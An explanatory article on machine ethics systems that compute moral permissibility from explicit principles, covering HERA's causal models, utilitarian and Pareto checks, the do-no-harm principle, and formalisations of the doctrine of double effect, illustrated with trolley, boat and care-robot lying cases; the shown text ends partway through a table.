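# Machine ethics systems that derive and explain moral permissibility from principles

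## What does it mean for a machine to derive a moral verdict from a principle?

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines whose behaviour towards people is ethically acceptable. Some of its systems work from an explicit principle. A person writes down a general condition that an action must meet and describes a situation in a formal language. The machine then works out whether the action meets the condition and explains why. The field is small. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for ethical machines of every kind and found 48 that researchers had built or had described closely enough for someone else to build.

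A robot might look after an elderly patient in her home. She ought to do her exercises, which would improve her health, but she refuses. The robot could get her to do them by telling her something false. May it lie? Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen, notes that the usual argument for care robots (people can stay longer in their own homes) assumes that no human caregiver has to supervise the robot all the time. An unsupervised robot needs some capacity to deal with morally relevant situations by itself.

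### The four parts of such a system

To answer the question about the lie, a machine needs a formal description of the case, called a situation model. For the lying robot, the model would list two options, lying and refraining. It would record what follows from each (the patient exercises, her health improves, she holds a false belief), what causes what, and how good or bad each of these facts is. For principles that depend on purposes, the model must also record what the robot intends.

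The machine also needs an ethical principle, a general condition such as "the action causes no bad consequence". A procedure, which may be a sum, a search through rules or a logical proof, then applies the principle to the model and outputs a verdict. Finally, the machine explains the verdict by citing the facts that settled it. For example, the explanation may be that lying is forbidden because it causes the patient to hold a false belief, which is labelled bad in the model.

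Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, gives a compact formal version. An ethical reasoner is a function

ER : (L × EE × A) → P(A)

where L is the language that describes situations, EE the set of "ethical encodings" (rules or utilities), A the set of actions, and P(A) the set of all subsets of A. Put in a situation, an encoding and the available actions, and out comes the set of actions that the reasoner recommends or allows. The definition has no place for an explanation, which is an extra demand on top of getting the answer. It also draws one line differently from the scheme above, since utilities sit with the ethical encoding here and not with the description of the case. That is more than bookkeeping. If a designer gives "patient deceived" the value −1 and "patient healthier" the value +5, much of the moral work is already done before any principle comes into play, whichever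 heading the numbers stand under.

Other researchers divide the process differently. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia use four interdependent types of model, through which an agent assesses its environment, reasons about its accountability and makes its choice. But the separation of facts from judgement recurs. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) introduced HERA, a software library that applies several rival principles to situations represented in one common format. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found that most of the systems it surveyed had something close to a two-stage design, in which one stage puts information about the world into logical or numerical form and another judges it.

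The first stage, establishing the facts, is the weak one. According to Dennis and Fisher, the published case studies either use very simple methods for it or let an outside "oracle" supply the facts. So in this literature, "deriving a verdict" means only working out what follows from a principle and a description of the situation, both usually written by a person.

### Permissible, forbidden, obligatory

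An action is permissible if it satisfies the principle and forbidden otherwise. It is obligatory if it is the only permissible option. For example, if a principle forbids the robot to lie and allows it to refrain, then refraining is obligatory. If the principle allows both, neither is obligatory. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually defines the obligatory as whatever it is impermissible to omit. The two definitions agree as long as at least one option is permissible, but they differ when the principle forbids every option. In that case, the machine cannot recommend any option, even though it has a verdict on each.

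Under consequentialist principles, only an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. The best-known family is utilitarianism, under which the right action produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone affected equally. The lie is permissible if the patient ends up better off and nobody else loses much.

Duty-based (or deontological) principles judge an action by whether it conforms to a rule or duty, such as keeping promises, not lying, or not using a person merely as a means. Such a principle can forbid the action that would have the best results. Some duty-based theories treat duties as absolute, while others let a weightier duty override a lighter one.

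Two thought experiments help distinguish moral principles. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing next to a large man on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path, which would kill him but save the five.

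A utilitarian who counts only lives must conclude that pulling the lever and pushing the man are both obligatory. A flat ban on killing forbids both. A principle that forbids harm as a means but tolerates some harm as a side effect can permit pulling the lever while forbidding the push. Pushing the man uses him to stop the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) applies the problem to a driverless train with five workers on one track and a child on the other.

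### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A manufacturer could ensure that the care robot never lies by leaving false sentences out of its repertoire, without giving it any principle. The philosopher James Moor drew the relevant distinction in 2006 and later restated it in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An implicit ethical agent, in his account, has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. His examples are cash machines that pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn a pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules and adjusts them to different kinds of situation.

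Moor also describes one type weaker than these two and one stronger. The weaker type, the ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The stronger type, the full ethical agent, has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends that research aim for explicit agents, because they are interesting enough to be worth building and modest enough that researchers might succeed.

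Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's test requires examining the machine's internal reasoning, which may be impossible in complex systems. They propose an external test instead. A machine counts as explicitly ethical if some theory of what is ethical predicts its behaviour better than any known rival theory, and nobody can guarantee that the machine will always comply with that theory. They consider a machine whose good behaviour is guaranteed to be only implicitly ethical.

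Their concern is partly legal. Product liability covers a toaster that malfunctions and electrocutes someone, but it is a poor fit for a machine that exercises its own judgement. Still, the test has the odd result that nearly all the systems described here would count as implicit, because anyone who has a program's fixed principle and complete situation model can predict what it will do. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this for at least one well-known case, the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed to veto unlawful strikes by autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher list the same governor among the explicit systems. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what the word "explicit" is for. Predictability matters when the question is who pays for the damage, but it is no defect when the question is whether the machine can justify what it did, and Moor's sense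 is more useful there.

### Where the principle comes from

Tolmeijer and colleagues trace a second distinction, between top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs, to a 2005 classification by Colin Allen and co-authors. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) briefly defines the terms. Top-down approaches apply an ethical theory from philosophy to the decision that the machine faces. Bottom-up approaches learn ethical behaviour from data. Hybrids learn some of what the theory needs, such as the utilities of outcomes, and then apply the theory top-down. A system may also learn the rules themselves from examples and then apply them like any other written rules.

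The most common argument for giving a machine explicit principles is that people can inspect its reasons. Dennis and Fisher observe that drivers tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but that people are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. Moor goes further and makes justification the main test of competence. Because humans often disagree about ethics, comparing a robot's choices with theirs may settle little, and he thinks it more credible to ask the robot for its justification and judge that.

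Explicit rules also have the advantage of consistency, since they give the same verdict whenever the relevant facts are the same, and a computer can check this exhaustively. Dennis describes such a check on a reasoner for pilotless aircraft, which ranks emergency plans by the ethical concerns they violate. The check covered every combination of violated concerns and confirmed that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. This guarantee covers only the choice between plans that somebody has already labelled with the concerns they violate, so the reasoner can still choose a worse plan if a label is wrong.

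Explicit rules can also require very little data. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, trained a medical adviser called MedEthEx on a single type of dilemma, a competent patient who refuses treatment. With three duties there were 18 possible cases, and the system needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered the rest. Eighteen cases is a very small set, but a doctor could read and dispute the resulting rule.

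The rival approach learns verdicts directly from many human judgements instead of deriving them from a principle. The best-known example is Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral judgements of everyday situations. This approach doesn't require anyone to choose an ethical theory first, which is an advantage because, as Dennis and Fisher concede, there is no consensus on the nature of morality or on how to decide between competing rules. It also doesn't need a hand-written model of each situation, because the input is ordinary language. Moor thought that computers' lack of commonsense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, and a model trained on large amounts of text has at least some of the knowledge that a hand-built program lacks. Dennis, who builds the explicit kind of system, points out that ordinary people make little use of philosophical frameworks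 and still function as moral agents.

According to *Specifying Agent Ethics*, top-down systems are generally easier to verify because they can draw on a long history of program verification for symbolic reasoning. Purely bottom-up systems are subject to the same verification difficulties as any machine learning system, and the results are probabilistic and rest on strong assumptions.

### The first programs

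Philosophers put moral principles into formal logic well before anyone ran them as programs. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), one of the latest attempts, credits a partial formalisation of Kant to Kroy in 1976. Work on such programs followed about a generation later. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, an ethicist, published a first paper with Chris Armen in 2004. A paper of theirs on implementing two ethical theories appears in the proceedings of the machine ethics symposium held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005). Several of the field's later branches already appear in the same volume, which has contributions on deontic logic for robots and on a utilitarian household robot.

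The simpler of the Andersons' two programs was Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. In its full form the calculation takes three numbers for each person and each action: how intense the pleasure or displeasure would be (from 2 down to −2), how long it would last, and how probable it is. It multiplies the three and adds up the products:

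total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

This version of the lying robot example uses invented numbers. If the robot lies, the patient will very likely exercise and feel somewhat better for ten days. Her daughter may well find out, and would then be very upset for two days. If the robot does not lie, nothing changes for either of them.

| Option | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
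|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Patient | +1 | 10 | 0.8 | +8 |
| Lie | Daughter | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Refrain | Patient | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Refrain | Daughter | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Lying scores 6 and refraining scores 0, so the lie is obligatory. The table has no row for the falsehood itself, which counts only through what people feel about it. This is a result of the principle used. A duty not to lie, applied to the same facts, would forbid the action.

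The verdict depends just as much on how the case is described. The version of Jeremy that Anderson and colleagues described in 2006 simplified the inputs and left out duration. The user chose one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood, which the program turned into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Without the column for days, the lie scores 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and refraining still scores 0, so the lie is now forbidden, even though the theory, the people and their feelings are the same.

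Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would not call this ethical reasoning. In their view, a machine that receives a table of numbers and maximises the total is no more an explicit ethical agent than a pocket calculator. Dennis and Fisher report that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first implementation, although the papers they cite for it date from 2009 and 2012, years after Jeremy.

The Andersons thought an ideal version of the program would have advantages over people. It would calculate strictly where people estimate, be impartial, and consider every available action. But they objected to its theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists think conflicts with intuition. Their second program, W.D., therefore drew on W. D. Ross's theory of seven prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and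 avoiding harm, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross tells the reader to use intuition when the duties conflict, but a programmer has to specify how to resolve the conflict.

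## How is a principle checked against a causal model of a situation?

Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, works from a table of pleasures that doesn't record what causes what. A utilitarian can do without that information, but it is essential for anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In the HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) library, Lindner and colleagues include it by describing each case as a small network of causes and effects. Bentzen (2016) had outlined the approach a year earlier in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, combining a logic of agency with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

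### The causal agency model

HERA represents a situation as a causal agency model, M = (A, C, F, I, u, W). Its six parts in the switch case are as follows.

- A is the set of action variables, each of which is true if the agent performs that action. Here a1 is throwing the switch and a2 is refraining.
- C is the set of consequence variables. c1 means that the one person on the side track dies, and c2 that the five on the main track die.
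- F is the set of structural equations, one for each consequence, which determine when it comes true: c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1, where ¬ means "not".
- I lists what the agent intends with each action. A bystander who throws the switch intends to throw it and to prevent the five deaths, so I(a1) = {a1, ¬c2}.
- u gives the utilities, whole numbers for how good or bad each fact is: u(c1) = −1 and u(c2) = −5 for the deaths, u(¬c1) = +1 and u(¬c2) = +5 for survival. The two actions have no value of their own.
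- W is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true, so there are two of them: the bystander throws the switch, or he refrains.

The sign := works in one direction only, so in c1 := a1 the action determines whether the person dies, and not the other way round. The right-hand side can combine several variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives an example: lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken, and canReadBook := lightOn. If the agent presses the switch and the bulb works, the light goes on and she can read. The state of the bulb is a background variable, a fact that the agent does not choose. The six-part model has no place for such facts, so other versions of HERA add a set B for them.

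The equations must also be acyclic, meaning that no variable may depend on itself through a chain of others. (A consequence depends on a variable if changing the variable would change the consequence under at least one setting of everything else.) Without loops, the computer can work through an option in order. It starts from the chosen action, calculates the consequences that depend only on actions, then those that depend on these, and so on until every consequence has exactly one value. However, the model can't represent feedback directly. For example, a patient may exercise because she is motivated and become more motivated because she exercises, but the model can include both links only if its author splits her motivation into "before" and "after".

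### Testing what causes what

To find out whether throwing the switch causes the one person's death, HERA changes the model and recalculates. The change is called an intervention. The program forces a variable to be true or false, ignoring that variable's own equation, and lets the other equations take their course. (The 2017 definition, read literally, leaves all the other variables at their old values, in which case nothing could ever cause anything else. Lindner and Bentzen's later wording makes clear that the program recalculates them.)

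A fact y is then a but-for cause of a fact φ in option w if both are true in w, and φ becomes false once an intervention makes y false. In symbols:

M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

The sign ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true in the situation on its left, and M{¬y} is the model after the intervention.

If the bystander throws the switch, a1 and c1 are both true. Forcing a1 to be false makes c1 false as well, because c1 := a1, so throwing the switch causes the death. If he refrains, a2 and c2 are true. Forcing a2 to be false leaves c2 true, because c2 depends on a1, which is still false. The variable a2 appears in no equation, so refraining never causes anything. Lindner and colleagues intend this result. In their models, an agent who refrains may let harm happen but does not directly cause it.

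The result depends on which variable stands for doing nothing. When the bystander refrains, "he does not throw the switch" (¬a1) is also true, and by the same test ¬a1 causes the five deaths, since forcing a1 to be true saves them. But HERA's principles about causing harm refer to the variable for the chosen action, a2, so this cause never counts. The model therefore excludes from the start the view that letting five people die is one way of causing their deaths.

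Interventions can also start in the middle of a causal chain. In HERA's version of the lying robot, an elderly man, Mr. Smith, is reluctant to exercise, and the robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie (a1) gives him a false belief (c1 := a1), the belief motivates him (c2 := c1), he exercises (c3 := c2) and he is healthy (c4 := c3). Forcing c1 to be false while a1 stays true describes a world in which the robot lies and Mr. Smith doesn't believe it. In that world he isn't motivated, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy, so the false belief is a but-for cause of his health. The doctrine of double effect needs this kind of test because it treats a harm that serves as a means differently from one that is a side effect.

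*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) attributes the limits of existing systems mainly to their lack of any mechanism for establishing causes, and counts HERA among the few exceptions.

### Adding up and comparing outcomes

The utilitarian and Pareto principles depend only on outcomes, not on causes or intentions. An option w is permissible under the utilitarian principle if and only if U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every available option w′. U(w) is the sum of the utilities of everything that holds in w, including the absence of a consequence (such as ¬c2) if that absence has a utility.

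A third case helps to separate the two principles. An overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person overboard, he drowns and the other three survive. Otherwise, all four drown. The equations of the switch case don't fit here because the biggest person dies under both options, so Lindner and colleagues use three consequences. The boat sinks if the crew refrain (c1 := ¬a1), the biggest person dies if they throw him overboard or the boat sinks (c2 := a1 ∨ c1), and the other three die if it sinks (c3 := c1). The biggest person's death has utility −1 and his survival +1, the deaths of the other three have a combined utility of −3 and their survival +3, and the sinking itself has no value.

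| Case | Option | What holds and has a value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Throw | one dies (−1), five live (+5) | +4 |
| Switch | Refrain | one lives (+1), five die (−5) | −4 |
| Lying | Lie | false belief (−1), good health (+5) | +4 |
| Lying | Refrain | poor health (−5) | −5 |
| Boat | Throw overboard | biggest person dies (−1), three live (+3) | +2 |
| Boat | Refrain | biggest person dies (−1), three die (−3) | −4 |

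In each case, acting has the higher total, so the utilitarian principle permits it and forbids refraining. Throwing the switch would still score higher, at −1 against −5 for refraining, if survival counted as 0 rather than as a gain, on the grounds that the five were alive to begin with. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) use the same encodings of the switch and the boat in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*. They leave the proper value of survival open and note that their findings do not depend on it.

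The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, forbids an option only if another option is better in some respect and worse in none. HERA calls this dominance. Option w dominates option w′ if and only if

1. every good consequence of w′ also holds in w,
2. w has a good consequence that w′ lacks, or w′ has a bad consequence that w lacks, and
3. every bad consequence of w also holds in w′.

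An option is permissible if no other option dominates it. "Good" and "bad" mean a utility above or below zero, regardless of its size.

In the switch case, refraining has one good consequence, that the person on the side track lives. Throwing the switch loses this consequence, so it fails condition 1 and does not dominate refraining. Refraining does not dominate throwing either, because it loses the good consequence that the five live. Both options are therefore permissible, and still would be with five thousand people on the main track.

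The lying case has the same result. Lying fails condition 3 because it causes a false belief, a bad consequence that honesty does not have. Honesty fails condition 1 because it lacks the good consequence of health. Neither option dominates the other, so the robot may lie or be honest.

In the boat case, refraining has no good consequences, so condition 1 holds trivially for throwing the biggest person overboard. Condition 2 holds because the three others live. The only bad consequence of throwing him overboard is his death, and he also dies if the crew refrain, so condition 3 holds too. Throwing him overboard therefore dominates refraining, so the Pareto principle forbids the crew to refrain.

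Kuhnert and colleagues trace the difference to whether the person who dies if someone acts would have died anyway. In the switch case, that person is not among the five who die if the bystander refrains. In the boat case, that person is one of the four who die if the crew do nothing. They find the same structure as the boat case when a hijacked airliner is heading for a populated area, since the passengers die whether or not the military shoots it down.

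The Pareto principle permits every option that the utilitarian principle permits. If one option dominates another, it has all of the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and is better in at least one respect, so its total utility is higher. A dominated option therefore never has the highest total. The converse is false, since the Pareto principle permits refraining in the switch case and the utilitarian principle does not.

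This makes HERA's Pareto principle very lenient. The original version, in Bentzen's 2016 outline, was stricter and said that the agent should make things better for most of those involved without making them worse for anyone. He thought this suited robots in most civilian settings, such as self-driving cars, and that looser principles might be necessary in disasters and in war. Read literally, his rule would forbid throwing the switch, since the person on the side track ends up worse off. HERA only requires that no other option be better in every respect.

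### Principles as formulas

The do-no-harm principle uses the causal part of the model. In 2019, Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, wrote it in a small logic that can state that a fact p is good, bad or neutral, that the agent intends p, or that p causes q, where "causes" stands for the but-for test. They wrote a second principle in the same logic, which looks only at the intrinsic value of the act. For an action α and the option wα in which the agent performs it, the conditions for permissibility are:

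- intrinsic-value principle: M, wα ⊨ ¬Bad(α)
- do-no-harm principle: M, wα ⊨ ⋀c (Bad(c) → ¬Causes(α, c))

The arrow means "if … then", and ⋀c uses "and" to join the statements for all consequences c and their negations. The do-no-harm principle therefore requires that if a consequence is bad, the action does not cause it.

HERA tests permissibility by model checking. It writes out the formula for the case at hand, and the action is permissible exactly when the formula is true in the model. For throwing the switch, the formula has four parts, one each for c1, ¬c1, c2 and ¬c2. The part for c1 is Bad(c1) → ¬Causes(a1, c1). The utility −1 makes Bad(c1) true, and the but-for test makes Causes(a1, c1) true, so this part is false. One false part makes the whole formula false, so throwing the switch is forbidden. For refraining, Causes(a2, c) is false whatever c is, so all four parts are true and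 refraining is permissible. These results hold only for this model, and HERA has to run the check again if an equation or a utility changes.

The 2019 paper misprints the definition of Bad(p) as 0 < u(p), which is the condition for Good(p). The correct condition is u(p) < 0. With the misprinted definition, the do-no-harm principle would still forbid throwing the switch, but the reason would be that doing so saves people.

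Lindner and Möllney call ¬Bad(α) the deontological principle. It permits both actions in the switch case because neither has a value of its own, although according to many textbooks deontology forbids diverting the trolley. They reply that a modeller who thinks that pulling the lever and killing the person are the same act can reasonably give that act a negative utility, which produces the textbook verdict. The verdict then follows from the modeller's choice of utility, since the principle does little more than check whether that number is negative. Similarly, in the lying case, the principle forbids the lie if the modeller assigns −1 to the act of lying, but permits it if the −1 is assigned to the false belief instead.

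One of the do-no-harm principle's two weaknesses is that an agent can always satisfy it by doing nothing. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics*, a set of teaching slides on HERA, states that this is because inaction counts as neutral and has no negative consequences. For example, the principle would permit a care robot to watch a patient choke without helping.

The other weakness comes from the but-for test. Lindner and Bentzen describe an agent who shoots someone already about to die of poison. The victim would have died without the shot, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death. Only the combined fact "shot or poisoned" is, and HERA tests single facts. The do-no-harm principle therefore permits the shot. It permits throwing the biggest person off the boat for the same reason: if a1 is forced to be false, the boat sinks and he drowns anyway, so throwing him overboard is not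 a but-for cause of his death. Some people would accept that verdict about the boat, where the death saves three others, but hardly anyone would accept it about the shooting. The mathematician Joseph Halpern, whose work on causation HERA draws on, has more elaborate definitions for such cases, but Lindner and colleagues considered them unnecessary for their examples.

### The robot and the software

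Lindner and colleagues built HERA into a humanoid robot called IMMANUEL, partly to study how people reason about ethics when they talk to a robot. IMMANUEL stores a set of causal agency models and a set of principles. The model checker takes one model and one principle and returns a verdict, together with the conditions of the principle that the action meets or violates. The robot then picks matching gestures and sentence patterns from a database. It might say that double effect forbids a lie because lying would use a bad means. The gestures are meant to make the robot seem to be thinking the case over. Because its models are already stored, the robot does not work out the situation from what it sees or hears.

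The library is free to download in two versions, one in Python and one in Prolog, a logic programming language. The Edinburgh slides use it for a practical class in which the example models are short text files. The Python version seems to have had little recent work, since its last release on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, was in October 2019. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a second implementation of the approach, Juno, which runs inside a framework for formally verifying agent programs. This lets Juno's developers check the reasoner itself as well as the actions it judges.

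### What the model leaves out

A causal agency model does not represent whom an action or its consequences affect. In the lying case, it does not record that the false belief and the good health both belong to Mr. Smith. If the robot deceived him and his neighbour got the health benefit, the variables, equations and utilities could stay the same, and so would every verdict. Most people would think the difference matters, since a person who gains from a deception has at least some compensation for it. The omission also affects the Pareto principle, which here compares lists of consequences, whereas Bentzen's original version compared how each person fares. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the lack of people in the model as a limitation. Lindner and Bentzen's 2018 version adds a set of people and records whom each action and consequence affects, for better or worse, so that it can express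 Kant's ban on treating someone merely as a means.

The basic model also has no probabilities or degrees. A consequence either happens or doesn't, so a one-in-a-hundred risk of a death must be modeled as a certain death or left out. Jeremy, though simple, could weight consequences by their likelihood.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, objects to HERA's hand-written models because the agent cannot revise them when it learns something new or moves to a new environment. Lindner and colleagues concede most of this. In an extension of their work, the robot spreads its belief over several models and updates it from people's praise and blame, but it learns only which consequences are good or bad, and a person still has to supply the causal equations.

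## How do machines apply the doctrine of double effect?

The doctrine of double effect is a principle for actions that have both a good and a bad effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used the idea to explain why a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. The philosopher Philippa Foot made it prominent again in 1967, in the paper that introduced the runaway trolley. In its usual modern form, it permits such an action if

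- the act itself is good or at least neutral,
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one,
- the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and
- the good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one.

Programmers took an interest in the doctrine partly because it permits throwing the switch and forbids pushing the man off the bridge, which is how most people judge the two cases. The utilitarian and Pareto principles can't distinguish the two cases because the outcomes are the same, and the do-no-harm principle forbids both actions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) also cites the law, where a crime usually requires a bad intention. The doctrine is also a demanding programming exercise because a single check involves causes, intentions and the size of the good and bad effects.

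### Five conditions on a causal model

Lindner and colleagues define the doctrine on HERA's causal agency models. Let c1, …, cn be the consequences that an action a causes according to the but-for test, and let ci ⇝ cj mean that ci is a but-for cause of cj. The action is permissible if and only if

1. u(a) ≥ 0 (the act itself is not bad),
2. u(ci) ≥ 0 for every ci that the agent intends (the agent intends nothing bad),
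3. u(ci) > 0 for at least one ci that the agent intends (the agent intends something good),
4. no pair has ci ⇝ cj, u(ci) < 0 and u(cj) > 0 (nothing bad is a means to something good), and
5. u(c1 ∧ … ∧ cn) > 0 (the consequences are good on balance).

The list of consequences has to include negations such as ¬c2, "the five do not die". (The published definition mentions only plain variables, which would leave the switch case without any good consequence.)

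In the lying case, the robot intends only Mr. Smith's health (c4, utility +5). But his false belief (c1, utility −1) is a but-for cause of his health, so it is a bad means to a good end, and the lie violates condition 4. If the modeller assigns the −1 to the act of lying, the lie violates condition 1 instead.

In the switch case, if the bystander throws the switch but the one person's death (c1) is forced to be false, the trolley takes the side track and the person there survives. The five also survive, because whether they die depends only on the switch (c2 := ¬a1). The one person's death is therefore a side effect, and throwing the switch is permissible.

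Changing c2 := ¬a1 to c2 := ¬c1, a variation not in Lindner and colleagues' paper, means that the five survive only because the one person dies. Forcing c1 to be false now makes c2 true, so the death is a means to saving the five, and the doctrine no longer permits the action.

| Condition | Lie | Throw switch | Throw switch, with c2 := ¬c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act not bad | holds | holds | holds |
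| 2. Nothing bad intended | holds | holds | holds |
| 3. Something good intended | holds | holds | holds |
| 4. No bad means | fails | holds | fails |
| 5. Good on balance | holds (+4) | holds (+4) | holds (+4) |
| Verdict | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |

The last two columns have the same outcomes, utilities and intentions, and the same utilitarian, Pareto and do-no-harm verdicts on throwing the switch. The double-effect verdict changes only because one equation in the situation model is different.

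The verdict on refraining is less clear. Lindner and colleagues' table of results marks the doctrine as not applicable to refraining, since it causes nothing in their models, but their text calls refraining permissible. Under a literal reading of the formula, refraining is forbidden, because an action without consequences has no good intended consequence and so fails condition 3. In the lying case, the robot would then have no permissible option.

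### Removing the person

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a theorem prover with a language called the deontic cognitive event calculus. This language extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ be true. In the event calculus, events start and end "fluents", which are facts that can change over time, such as "the trolley is on track 1".

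These operators need special treatment because ordinary logic allows swapping names that refer to the same thing. If a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife, then swapping the names leads to the unjustified conclusion that she knows Moe is the killer, even if she has never heard of him. Their prover, ShadowProver, prevents such swaps by replacing each statement about a mental state with an opaque symbol before passing the problem to an ordinary prover. It then applies separate rules for beliefs, obligations and so on, and alternates between the two steps until it finds a proof or can derive nothing new.

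For an action α at time t, with background facts Γ and a time horizon H, the conditions are as follows.

- **F1.** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2.** Its net utility exceeds a threshold γ. In symbols, Σy (Σf∈S μ(f, y) − Σf∈E μ(f, y)) > γ, where S and E are the sets of fluents that the action starts and ends, μ(f, y) is the utility of fluent f at time y, and y runs from t + 1 to H.
- **F3a.** The agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds without the other good effects.
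- **F3b.** The agent intends no bad effect.
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

Because F2 sums utilities over time, a lasting harm counts for more than a brief one. But F2 doesn't count the benefit of saving people on the track, because they are alive before and after the action, so no fluent starts or ends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord seem to avoid this problem by simulating each scenario with and without the action.

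To check F4, the program removes the entities involved in the bad effect and tests whether the good effect still comes about. Effect f is a means to a later effect g if g no longer holds once the program deletes from Γ every statement that mentions anything involved in f. (The printed formula deletes all the other statements instead, evidently by mistake.) For example, throwing a stone at a window is a means to breaking it, because the window stays whole without the stone.

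They ran the system on two trolley scenarios, with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death had a utility of −1, and γ was 0.5. The switch scenario was described in 39 statements and the push scenario in 38, and each took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to simulate. The programmers told the agent that it ought to save the two people, and the prover derived from this that it intended to save them. F1, F3a and F3b held in both scenarios, and checking them took 0.57 seconds in total. F4 held for the switch (proved in 0.49 seconds) but failed for the push (0.055 seconds). If the third person is removed from the side track, the trolley still turns off and the two people survive, whereas if he is removed from the footbridge, nothing stops the trolley.

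Their informal statement of the doctrine has a fifth condition, which they left out of the program. If the action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. Checking this requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in circumstances that do not hold, which is computationally hard. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) likewise treats the full doctrine as expressible only in a logic with counterfactual statements.

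F4 would also forbid the agent to stop the trolley with its own body, because the trolley would hit the pair if the agent weren't there. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes an amended doctrine that allows a harmful means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. The agent must know both that the harm falls only on agent a and that it is itself agent a. The amended conditions on prohibition and utility depend on the agent's beliefs at the time, so an agent with mistaken beliefs can comply with them.

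### Tracing the path

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia also start from the event calculus in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), but they write it in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every consistent set of conclusions from rules with exceptions. They object that programmers had been doing the moral reasoning in advance. In an early trolley program, for example, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya labelled a killing "iKill" if it was intentional and "niKill" if not, so the program could apply the rule against intentional killing just by checking the label.

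Berreby and colleagues identify consequences by tracing the causal chain that actually occurred. A fluent, meaning a condition that can change over time, is a consequence of an event that occurred and started it. An event is a consequence of the fluents it required, and the consequences of a consequence also count. They avoid the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. That test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome, as when someone shoots a person already dying of poison.

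Saving people requires a separate definition, because the trolley's collision with the five never happens and so has no place in the actual chain. One event prevents another if it ends something that the other needed, directly or further down the chain, while the other requirements were in place and the other event did not occur. An action is then impermissible if it leads to a bad event that causes a good event or prevents another bad one. (Further rules cover actions that work by preventing something good.)

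In the switch case, the solver lists the switching itself as what prevents the collision with the five. The collision with the one person comes later and prevents nothing. In the push case, Berreby and colleagues find that the onlooker's collision with the train prevents the collision with the five, so pushing him is impermissible. The program does not represent intentions. Its designers hold that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so they merge the conditions on means and intention.

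In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) apply a later version to a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a serious disease. Under treatment gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| Treatment (per 100 patients) | Cured | Killed | Act utilitarianism | Double effect |
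|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | forbidden | permissible |
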